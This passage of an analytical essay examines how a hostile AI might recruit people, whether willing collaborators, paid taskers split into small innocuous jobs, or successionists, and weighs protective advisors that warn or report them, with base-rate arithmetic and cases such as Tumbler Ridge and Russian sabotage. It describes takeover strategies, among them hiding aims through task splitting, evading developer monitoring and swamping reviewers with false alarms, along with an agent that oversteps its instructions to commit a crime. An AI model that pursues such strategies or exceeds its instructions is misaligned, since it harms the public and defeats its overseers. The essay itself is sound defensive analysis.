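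He can also avoid the companies altogether by running a model himself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Nobody monitors that copy, and its owner can retrain it to refuse less. How far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones matters a lot to someone planning a technically difficult attack, but much less to the technician, who needs help with a rental contract.

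If an advisor refuses to help a willing collaborator rent the servers, he can turn to the hostile AI, which wants them rented and would presumably help. Refusal should therefore matter mainly where the advisor controls something that the hostile AI can't easily replace, such as a payment account or the user's passwords. Even then, the user could take back control, though it would take him some time.

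Refusal does have the advantage that mistakes do little harm. If an advisor wrongly declines to rent a server, the user is annoyed and rents it himself. A mistaken report to the police could harm him much more.

### Telling someone else

OpenAI has had a policy for reporting users to the police since at least August 2025. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, quotes the company as saying it sends the conversations of users "who are planning to harm others" to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* adds that OpenAI does not automatically refer users who talk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) also hands over user data when the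 law requires it, or when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

Most willing collaboration would fall well below these thresholds. A reviewer who read all of the technician's messages would find a man renting computers for an AI that had promised him money. He might be contributing to a catastrophe, but the reviewer would have no grounds to refer the case because he is not threatening anyone with imminent physical harm.

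The hardest case so far did not involve a hostile AI. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home and then six people at a school, before killing herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said that its automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

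Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police some months before the letter. The new criteria allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, a method or a time. OpenAI says it would have referred the shooter's account under them. It also found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, and promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports further commitments, including direct contacts with Canadian police. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

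Governments then turned to legislation and the courts. In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose on chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). One advocate told Ridder that the bill's effect would depend heavily on the details. On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The province complained that the company would not give it the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable for what AI does (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

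The Spanish-language opinion piece *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, in Diario Las Américas, gives reasons to doubt that a call to the police would have saved eight people. The police already knew the shooter and had visited her home over her mental health. They had once taken guns from the house and returned them when the legal owner asked. They had never had custody of the shotgun used at the house or the main weapon used at the school. However, the province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that management overruled them. If a court finds this true, OpenAI's detection worked and the failure was in how the company responded.

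### The false alarms

OpenAI was looking for people who wrote about violence. Willing collaborators are probably much rarer, so even if an advisor could detect them very accurately, most of the people it flagged could be innocent.

Suppose that 100 million people have advisors and that 1,000 of these people, or one in 100,000 (an invented rate), are willing collaborators. Suppose also that the advisors detect 99% of collaborators and raise a false alarm about only 0.1% of everyone else. They will report 990 collaborators and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a hundred will be true. The table shows how these results change when one assumption changes at a time.

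| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Advisors detect only 30% of collaborators | 300 | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| False alarms fall to 0.001% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| One user in 1,000 is a collaborator | 99,000 | 99,900 | 50% |

Improving the detection of collaborators would hardly help, because it is already nearly perfect. For half the alerts to be correct at the original base rate, the developers would have to cut false alarms by a factor of 100.

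The real numbers could easily be worse, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is very hard to achieve when judging intent. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns of behaviour over many sessions. Advisors would also check people repeatedly. If they reassessed everyone monthly, and each month's errors were independent, about 1.2% of innocent users, or 1.2 million people, would trigger an alarm within a year.

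A hostile AI could deliberately set off false alarms by sending suspicious offers to large numbers of uninterested people, since some of their polite replies would be flagged. The police would then have less time for the AI's actual helpers.

Human reviewers can remove many of the errors. At half an hour each, the 101,000 alerts in the base case would take about 28 people a full year, which a large company could afford. If the reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent users and kept 90% of the collaborators, about 890 collaborators and 1,000 innocent users would remain. This assumes that reviewers can tell the two groups apart by reading their conversations. They might not be able to, because a lonely user who pretends to conspire with a chatbot may write much the same things as a user who means it.

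A mistake may lead only to an unpleasant phone call from a tactful official, but some mistakes do much more harm. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls parents who came under suspicion because they photographed their child in the bath, and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists.

### Loyalty to the user and duty to others

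The strongest reason for an advisor to report a collaborator is that the people he endangers never agreed to the risk, whereas he chose his advisor and can dismiss it. The advisor may also be the only other party that knows his plans. If a correct warning gives a willing collaborator no new reason to stop, an advisor that answers only to him may be unable to prevent the harm. Gwern's view that a user's ethics are not the developer's problem is easier to hold about users in general than about one user with an identifiable victim.

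Mental-health professionals face a similar conflict, and American law often requires them to warn people whom a patient credibly threatens. British Columbia wants the courts to hold OpenAI to a comparable duty. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that in November OpenAI asked the court not to hold it to the standard for psychotherapists.

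OpenAI's argument has some merit, whatever one thinks of its conduct in this case. TechCentral.ie quotes Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who notes that therapists have a licence, training in assessing threats, and strict legal standards to meet. AI companies have none of these. She also worries that automated monitoring would flag members of minority groups more often because of biases in the training data.

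The argument for loyalty to collaborators rests mostly on the effect on other users, not on whether collaborators deserve it. People tell a personal advisor things they would tell nobody else, but only if they trust it. When OpenAI disclosed its policy on police referrals in 2025, Al-Sibai found users furious, even though this was a general chatbot. Being reported by a guardian angel that reads all of a person's email is a much more alarming prospect.

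In the simple model of protection above, each ten-point fall in adoption leaves another 7.2% of ordinary targets unprotected (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8). If fear of reporting caused one such fall and a hostile AI tried to manipulate a million people, 72,000 more of them would be unprotected, about 73 times the 990 collaborators whom the advisors might catch. Reporting would still be worthwhile if the average collaborator did more than 73 times as much damage as the average person who was tricked. That could be true, because a knowing helper can plan ahead and keep going, but it is a lot to assume. The comparison also overstates the benefit of reporting, since collaborators would be the first to get rid of an advisor that informs on them.

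Nobody has measured how far adoption would fall. The Aldous trial offers a little evidence that it might not fall much, since 80% of participants chose to talk to the chatbot even though they knew programme administrators would see everything they wrote. But people in a rehabilitation programme are used to supervision, and refusing might have looked bad. The practitioners Blasiak interviewed were more pessimistic, and thought a single misinterpretation or badly timed message could permanently put someone off seeking help.

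Reporting can also make dissuasion harder. A man who is half inclined to accept a hostile AI's offer might talk it over with his advisor, and a seven-point change of mind could stop him. But if he knows that the advisor may call the police, he will probably keep quiet or talk it over with the hostile AI instead. The developer could keep the reporting secret, but only until the first arrest, after which people would have good reason to distrust every advisor.

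Some of the conflict disappears if users agree to the reporting beforehand. TechCentral.ie describes proposals for companies to state clearly when they may pass data to the police, and for independent bodies to set the rules and assess threats without exposing users' identities. Forethought's optional alert to a trusted third party goes further by letting the user choose who is told. Someone who worries that an AI might one day win him over could name his sister, and the advisor would be doing what he asked if it called her. The alert would not help with someone who already wants an AI to recruit him, because he would not turn it on.

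Work accounts may be the easiest place to require advisors to report their users. Employees of an AI laboratory already expect some monitoring at work, and they can keep an advisor at home that doesn't report them. At a firm with 10,000 staff, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms per round of checks, few enough for a security team to investigate discreetly. The share of alerts that are true would be no higher than before unless collaborators were more common at the firm, but each true alert would matter more because these employees have the access a hostile AI would want.

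## People who would help for money

A hostile AI with money could hire from a much larger group than the people who agree with it. Payment works on people who don't share the AI's aim or have never asked what it is, and even on some who dislike it. Many of those it hired would never need to learn what they were working for. For example, a technician who rents servers for a share of the profits doesn't need an opinion on what the AI will do with the servers.

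### How small tasks hide the aim

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares an AI agent that hires people to the planner in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what he needs to know. Krook calls the hired people "taskers". An agent with a user's login and credit card can message a tasker, fill in the forms and pay on ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. In one of Krook's scenarios, the user gives the agent a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime to reach it.

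Suppose a hostile AI wants computers running somewhere its developer won't look. One person signs a lease, another accepts a delivery, and a third plugs in the machines. Each has done an ordinary job and has no reason to feel uneasy, and their advisors may not notice anything wrong either.

Dividing the work like this means the AI has to fit the pieces together, and one unreliable tasker can hold up everyone else. The approach is also much less useful when the help depends on someone's access, because an employee who hands over a password usually realises that he is giving away something he is supposed to protect, even if he doesn't know what the buyer wants it for.

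### What AI agents have hired people to do

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks, or "bounties", for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February. They traced 99 of these to software connections rather than the ordinary web page. People can use these connections too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the bounties. But some accounts posted tasks less than a minute apart, and one asked workers to send their results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use.

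Much of the work was harmless. One agent posted a bounty for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. But roughly 12% to 17% of the bounties looked abusive, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. A bounty for opening email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one for help with one-time passcodes, which people use to confirm a login, drew 79. The median price was $25 per worker.

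Seven bounties asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Almost anyone would accept a task like that, and nothing in it indicates what the answer is for. Workers also could not reliably tell whether software was hiring them, because the site's data labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases.

It is much less clear which tasks people carried out. Requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places they advertised. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent in proof, but the requester neither accepted the work nor paid for it. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters routinely get work for free this way.

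*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later audit, examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised a real task. Of these, 48.5% required someone to act in the physical world, and 31% asked for proof of the worker's identity. Requesters had already cancelled more than half. Only 72 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from 20 displayed names. This audit also couldn't show who did the work or whether anyone got paid, because it covers only what requesters asked for.

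So the market for AI employers was still small in the first half of 2026, and partly a novelty. But a site that advertises AI employers can attract plenty of applicants, including for tasks that should have made them suspicious. None of these bounties was advertised as coming from a hostile AI, so we can't infer from the applications how many people would have applied to one that was.

### When a helper stops being unwitting

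The best-described case of people drifting from ignorance into knowledge is the money mule, someone who moves money on another person's behalf, often through their own bank account. IC3's *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, sorts mules by how much they know:

- An unwitting mule doesn't know that he is part of a criminal scheme. He generally believes he is helping an employer or a romantic partner.
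- A witting mule ignores warning signs or is wilfully blind to them. Bank staff may have warned him, but he continues to open accounts.
- A complicit mule knows what his role is. He may advertise his services and recruit others.

According to IC3, witting money mules generally begin as unwitting ones, and their work may not change at all. For example, a man might forward money believing he has found an office job, then keep forwarding it after his bank calls to say that it looks stolen.

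A hostile AI's paid helper would stop being unwitting once he had good reason to suspect what he was working for and carried on without finding out. He would still not quite be a willing collaborator, but his ignorance would be partly his own fault, since he could have asked. He might also prefer not to know, because he could then take the money and still think well of himself.

A protective advisor makes this comfortable position harder to keep. Once it tells him plainly what he is working for, he has to stop or go on knowingly. He will probably stop if he was honestly mistaken, but if he goes on, the warning has turned an unwitting helper into a willing collaborator. The advisor would still have been right to warn him. There would be fewer helpers, but the advisor would already have failed to persuade those who remained.

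Some of these people may continue for a reason other than money. A booklet from the U.S. Department of Justice gives the witting mule's motive as financial gain or "an unwillingness to acknowledge their role". To stop, a person with the second motive has to admit that he has been helping criminals for weeks. An advisor that made it easy to quit might be more likely to get him to stop than one that described in detail the harm he had done.

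IC3 warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if they don't continue. A mule who wants to stop but is threatened this way becomes a coerced helper, and an advisor meant to help people stop could be useful to him again.

### Employees who would sell a login

Almost anyone can be a money mule, because almost everyone can open a bank account. Fewer people have a login to a large company's systems, and surveys suggest that a minority of employees might sell theirs. *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026), by the British fraud-prevention organisation Cifas, reports that 13% of employees had sold their login details to a former colleague in the past year or knew someone who had. Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Eight Workers Has Sold Their Corporate Logins* adds that the sample was 2,000 British employees of companies with at least 1,000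 staff.

Both headlines are misleading, because the 13% includes people who only knew a seller. If five or six colleagues knew about each seller, and nobody knew about more than one, only about 2% of employees would have sold anything, which is still 20 people in a company of 1,000.

The survey's findings on attitudes are easier to interpret. Of the respondents, 13% said selling access was "justifiable" and 75% said it was completely unjustified. Approval rose with seniority, from 32% of senior managers to 36% of directors and 43% of top executives. This is worrying if true, since senior people tend to have the most valuable access. But 81% of business owners also approved, which is strange enough to raise doubts about how many owners were in a sample of large companies' employees, and whether they understood the question.

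Respondents also risk nothing by calling something justifiable, and the buyer in the question was a former colleague, whom the seller might like and trust. Familiar buyers seem to have been common in another survey, described by FF News. In that survey, 59% of office workers admitted taking information from a company network, and 47% of those said a third party had received it. The third party was often a new employer, though 17% said someone they didn't know had approached them. A hostile AI would usually be a stranger too, unless it had spent time getting to know the employee.

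### People hired online for sabotage

Russia's campaign of sabotage in Europe since 2022 is probably the closest human parallel. The recruiters are far away, contact people through messaging apps, and pay them for physical acts that the recruiters can't safely carry out themselves. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators up to February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence.

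Money was the most important motive. Some perpetrators sympathised with the Kremlin, but ICCT found only one of them who wasn't also motivated by payment. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which draws on a workshop the British defence institute held in Warsaw in November 2025, cites a former Polish intelligence officer's estimate that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. This is one person's estimate, but it agrees with ICCT's independent count.

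The sums were often small. RUSI lists offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera, and up to $10,000 for murder. According to ICCT, most of those who travelled abroad for a job received only a few hundred euros. Recruiters often began with a simple task for very little money, then offered more pay for more serious work, sometimes including arson or explosives. As with the mule, this gradual change can lead people to do something they might have refused if a stranger had proposed it at the start.

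Many of the perpetrators, including some of the teenagers, didn't know who was paying them. But a man who sets fire to a warehouse for a stranger knows he is committing arson and is willing to do it. If the stranger were a hostile AI, the man would be helping it unwittingly, but he might not care if an advisor told him. The person who phones the library would probably be horrified to learn the same thing.

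ICCT counts 26 of the 172 as "believers" with a clear pro-Kremlin stance. All but one of them knew they were working for Russian intelligence, and most also accepted payment, often several thousand euros. They include the group led by Dylan Earl, who organised an arson attack on a Ukrainian-owned warehouse in London. The BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* reports that Earl contacted the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, through Telegram and said he was keen to carry out "missions".

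The Independent reports that the court heard a less flattering description of the same man, as someone who belonged to many pro-Russian channels but acted out of "simple and ugly greed". Both descriptions could be accurate. People caught spying tend to have several motives, and they may not know which one led them to do it. ICCT's categories are therefore a rough guide to what would have stopped each person.

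Recruiting Earl was safe for the recruiters, whatever his motive was. The judge observed in the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), that the operation had exposed no Russian national to discovery or capture. An AI that recruited people online would face even less risk from the police in the country where they lived, though it might face more risk from its own developer.

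The perpetrators took most of the risk, and the recruiters didn't always pay. Several participants in RUSI's workshop said recruits often don't receive the promised sum. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used vehicle instead of the €10,000 he had been promised. Earl was supposed to receive £9,000 but got less because he had gone ahead early without his handler's approval. The recruiters still seem to have found people, perhaps because new recruits can't ask the previous ones what happened to them.

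There is some disagreement about how disposable these people are. Of the 145 people covered in *Russia's low-level agents* (Schuurman, 2026), more than a third had taken part in several operations. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that Russian services hope their low-level agents will progress to more productive work, as some did in Soviet times. A recruiter who wants to use someone again has a reason to pay him, and so would a hostile AI.

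### Payment now and a reward after the AI has won

A helper whom the AI pays for each job as it is done doesn't have to rely entirely on the AI's good character. If it cheats him, he loses the pay for one job and can refuse the next. A third party can also hold the money until the work is finished, as RentAHuman is supposed to do, though neither safeguard is perfect.

The promise Karnofsky imagines, of better treatment once the AIs are in charge, is a much worse bargain for the helper. He does all his work first, and by the time his reward is due he has nothing left to withhold. No court could make the AI keep its promise, even a written one, because the AI would have just defeated the institutions that enforce contracts. Complaining to other possible helpers wouldn't hurt the AI either, because it would no longer need any.

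The AI might keep its word all the same. If it controlled most of the world's resources, it could make one technician extremely rich at almost no cost to itself, so even a weak preference for keeping promises might be enough. But the technician has no good way to find out whether it has that preference. (The AI has a similar problem, since it can't easily tell whether he will do what he promised.)

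One reply is that the AI could earn his trust by keeping smaller bargains first. It could pay him on time for every job, perhaps for years, and introduce him to other people it had paid. We usually judge people's promises by their record, and he could judge the AI's the same way.

How much a record of kept promises proves depends on what a dishonest AI would have done in the same position. Suppose the technician thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI would honour its big promise, and it then keeps ten small ones. An honest AI would have kept all ten. If a dishonest one would have kept each promise half the time, his estimate should rise to about 99%. But a dishonest AI that is planning ahead has good reason to keep small promises while it still needs help. If it would have kept each one 95% of the time, his estimate should rise only to about 16%.

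The most informative test would be a bargain that the AI could have gained by breaking, with no later consequences for itself. There may be very few such bargains before it has won, because it nearly always needs the helper, or other people who might hear from him. And if it could cheat without anyone finding out, the helper wouldn't learn that it hadn't cheated. So a record of small payments is good evidence that the AI will make the next small payment, but poor evidence about what it will do after it has won.

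People may not reason this way. Ten on-time payments prove little, but someone who has received them will probably trust the payer more than he should. An advisor could point out this mistake, and the helper would want to know about it.

### What a warning can still change

The paid helper's decision depends on his belief that he will be paid and left unharmed. If either part of that belief is false, telling him so may still change his mind. Some participants in RUSI's workshop similarly wanted campaigns to tell potential saboteurs that their recruiters would treat them as expendable and wouldn't protect them.

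The warning about pay works best when the payer cheats. A hostile AI could defeat it by paying, and at RentAHuman's median price, 10,000 small tasks would cost only $250,000. An honest advisor would then have to admit that the money was likely to arrive.

Very large promises are also hard to discredit. The technician in the earlier example would refuse once he thought the chance of payment was below 20%. If the AI promised him something worth ten times as much to him after its victory, he would refuse only below 2%. It may be easy to show him that the promise is doubtful, but much harder to bring him down to 2%. (Most people don't value a fortune in strict proportion to its size, which helps the advisor a little.)

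That leaves the danger to the helper himself, for which the human cases are a poor guide, because most of the paid helpers in them didn't think they were endangering everyone, themselves included. A mule's victims are usually strangers. An employee who sells a login may harm his company, but he can find another job. About half of the perpetrators in ICCT's data didn't live in the country they attacked, and left immediately afterwards. Nobody could get away like this if a hostile AI took over the world. Some people who would burn down a warehouse for €1,000 would presumably refuse to help with a takeover if they believed that was what they were being paid for.

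But a helper who believes this may still help if he thinks his own part makes little difference. Suppose the technician would lose 10,000 points if the AI won, and helping is otherwise worth 40 points to him, as in the original example. If he thinks renting the servers raises the AI's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, he should subtract 10 points, which leaves 30, so he still helps. He refuses if he thinks it raises the chance by more than 0.4 percentage points, because his expected loss is then greater than 40 points.

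Splitting the work into small tasks therefore hides its purpose, and it also lets someone who discovers the purpose tell himself that his part hardly matters, or that somebody else would do it for the same money. A warning about the danger should be more persuasive to people whose access is rare, since they can't so easily tell themselves this. Their refusal would also do the most good.

The advisor would have to be careful how it described the danger. If the technician concluded that the AI was very likely to win whatever he did, refusing would seem riskier than helping, because the AI had promised to treat its helpers better. To stop him from helping, the advisor would need to show him that the promise was worth very little, or that the AI could still lose and his refusal would make that more likely.

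## People who want the outcome: ideology, accelerationism and grievance

A helper who wants an AI to win doesn't need a promise of payment, and hearing that it might lose could make him try harder. ICCT found a few people like this among Russia's saboteurs. They knowingly sided with Russia and usually took its money as well. They had an existing country to admire, whereas a hostile AI would have to look for people who already wanted something it was going to do, or who could persuade themselves that they did.

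Some people want AI to inherit the world. Many more are angry at the world as it is, and a few of those want it destroyed. The first group has published its arguments, so it is easier to tell what its members would and wouldn't support.

### The argument for being succeeded

Successionism has had serious defenders for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which humanity's artificial offspring had displaced it, and he did not regard this as a tragedy. In *Robot* (1999), he proposed that people give these offspring every advantage, retire comfortably, and bow out.

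Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on teaching machines by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
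4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The successors might be augmented humans rather than pure AIs, and Sutton grants that the results could be good or bad. His weakest claim is probably that intelligence brings power, since the most intelligent people alive mostly don't hold much power. The claim may still hold when the gap in intelligence is much larger than any between people.

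Sutton also encourages people to feel good about succession. He counts the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. The designers of an intelligent machine would understand how its intelligence works and could change it, whereas parents can have children without that understanding. He thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that humans should not resist their rise.

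Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about the successor. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* covers his idea of a "worthy successor", an entity that is more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore has more moral value. He has organised an invite-only symposium on the subject. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and that Faggella told him he was brave to have come.

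In Faggella's interview *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. As the title indicates, he is willing for humanity to step aside only if the AIs are conscious.

A better argument for wanting succession leaves inevitability out:

1. A being matters because of what it can experience, understand and value, and its species is irrelevant.
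2. AIs could eventually have these capacities to a far greater degree than people, and there could be far more of them.
3. So a future that belonged to such AIs could contain much more of what matters than any future that belonged to people.
4. Other things being equal, a future that contains more of what matters is better.

Someone could accept this argument without hating people, out of a wish to be fair to minds unlike their own. Many people already reject the idea that a being's species determines how much it matters.

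### Why the argument doesn't recommend a hostile AI

One way to resist the conclusion is to deny that something better can outweigh people's value. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, so we should preserve them. They would consider a successor only if some other threat, such as an incurable virus, had brought humanity close to extinction. Its task would then be to preserve humanity's value and pass it on.

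A successionist can reply that AIs might be sentient, conscious and rational too. That would give AIs a claim to exist, but it wouldn't cancel the claims of people already here. Most parents would agree that a happier child is possible, but they wouldn't see that as a reason to get rid of the child they have.

A more damaging problem for a would-be collaborator is that the argument concerns what AIs *could* be like, while he has to decide about a particular one. Karnofsky's warning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* applies here, since an AI that took over would probably pursue goals unrelated to anything people value. Such an AI might deserve rights and still be a terrible ruler, as many people would be.

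The argument that succession is inevitable has the same gap. Even if some AI will eventually take over, it doesn't follow that this one should, or that it should do so now. If anything, inevitability makes the choice of successor more important. Patel accepted all four parts of Sutton's argument and still wasn't reassured. He compared the situation to Russia before the revolution, where someone who agreed that the tsar was making a mess of things would still want to know what kind of change was being offered before supporting it.

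Sutton's own view seems to rule out helping a hostile AI. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this very important. He also thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, as a person who secretly helped an AI overpower everyone else would be doing.

Forethought presents a more careful argument related to the successionist one, in which people hand important decisions to AIs because the AIs would make those decisions much better. It favours AIs that reflect on their values and revise them in response to careful philosophy, because an AI that locked in something close to current human values would probably miss almost all the value the future could have. This reasoning counts even more heavily against a hostile AI with fixed goals, which would lock in goals that nobody had chosen for their wisdom.

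A successionist also has a third option besides a hostile AI and permanent human rule. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Faggella interviews Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI alignment and the foundations of value. Carlsmith suggests that civilisation could use AI to become wiser, without AI replacing humanity, and decide about successors later, when it knew more.

Waiting can be worth a lot to a successionist. Suppose he gives 100 points to a future under a worthy successor, 40 to one that people run permanently, and 0 to one under an AI with worthless goals. If those were the only possibilities, and his help would be decisive, he should help an AI only if he thought it more than 40% likely to be worthy. But suppose he also thinks that people, left alone, have a 50% chance of eventually building a worthy successor. Leaving them alone is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 ×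 40 = 70 points, so he should help the AI only if he thinks it more than 70% likely to be worthy.

These numbers are invented, and a successionist with a lower opinion of humanity would have a lower threshold. If he gave permanent human rule 5 points and thought people had only a 10% chance of ever building a worthy successor, the threshold would be 14.5%, and he might need very little evidence to reach it. So an advisor may be more likely to persuade a successionist by asking what people could still achieve than by criticising the AI.

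### Accelerationists mostly expect people to benefit

Accelerationism is about speed and restraint in AI development, whereas successionism is about who ends up in charge. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both annoy people who want AI development to slow down. In an interview, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) and Faggella compared them as separate views. Faggella also wants what TechTarget calls the right amount of AI regulation, which is not a typical accelerationist position.

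The best-known recent accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. But he also says that people will always be the masters of technology, and that the Earth could easily support 50 billion of them. Someone who wants more people than ever, with AI working for them, has no reason to help an AI that intends to get rid of humanity.

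Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, is harder to classify. In its founding notes, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. A reader could take this as successionism or as a fairly relaxed attitude to the distant future. Many people who put "e/acc" in their online profiles probably meant only that they liked technology and disliked regulators.

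Older manifestos differ even more. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and seemed to relish the prospect. In their *#Accelerate Manifesto* (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek wanted to speed up technology to get beyond capitalism, for the benefit of workers. Terrorism researchers use "accelerationism" for another belief, common among violent neo-Nazis, that attacks can hasten the collapse of society. Only accelerationists of this last kind have a record of violence, and they have little to do with Silicon Valley.

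Even the milder view seems to be rare. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. About 64% wanted developers either to hold off on superhuman AI until they could show it was safe and controllable, or never to build it. The institute had an interest in the result, but the wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

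An accelerationist who expects people to benefit should be among the easiest ideological helpers to stop, since a takeover would defeat his purpose. But it is hard to get him to believe the warning. He may have spent years hearing about dangers he considered exaggerated, and he may suspect that the latest one is another excuse for control. An advisor he chose himself, which had agreed with him that some earlier alarms were exaggerated, would have a better chance of persuading him than a government announcement.

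### Accepting succession, wanting it and helping

A person can find succession acceptable without wanting it, or want it without being willing to act on it. Helping a particular hostile AI requires nerve as well as further beliefs, including that this AI would be a good successor, that it can win, and that its victory would justify what happens to everyone else along the way.

Moravec, Sutton and Faggella accept AI succession or want some version of it, but none of them asks anyone to help an AI seize power. Some of their readers could go further, but agreeing with Sutton is not enough reason to count someone as a potential collaborator.

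Polls on AI in government are even further removed from collaboration. IE University in Spain found in 2019 that 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI that would have access to the respondents' data. Support was 51% across the European countries and 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against the idea. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it and 60% of Americans opposed it.

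Someone who answers yes in these polls may mainly dislike politicians. The AI in the question would take its seats under rules that people had made and could presumably change. A supporter might be horrified by an AI that took power by force and could not be voted out. So the polls measure interest in delegating decisions to AI, which falls short even of accepting succession. The polls also predate ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever used an AI they could talk to.

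Surveys about destruction come closer to what a hostile AI might look for, although they mostly don't mention AI at all.

### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but Bostrom expects that hundreds would each destroy at least one city. He reasons that for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, a large enough population will include someone who chooses it.

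Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge for perceived injustice, extortion, delusion, a taste for destruction, or curiosity about what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred by anything. He bases this guess on how varied people are and offers no survey or crime statistics for it, so the true number could be quite different.

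Bostrom notes that both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. He thinks they would probably have used them.

People who want to cause enormous destruction usually can't, and that is mostly what has protected everyone else. A capable hostile AI could change this by supplying the planning and technical skill they lack, while they do the physical work and provide a legal identity. Working with them would be risky for the AI, because they might not keep its secrets and might destroy more than it wants.

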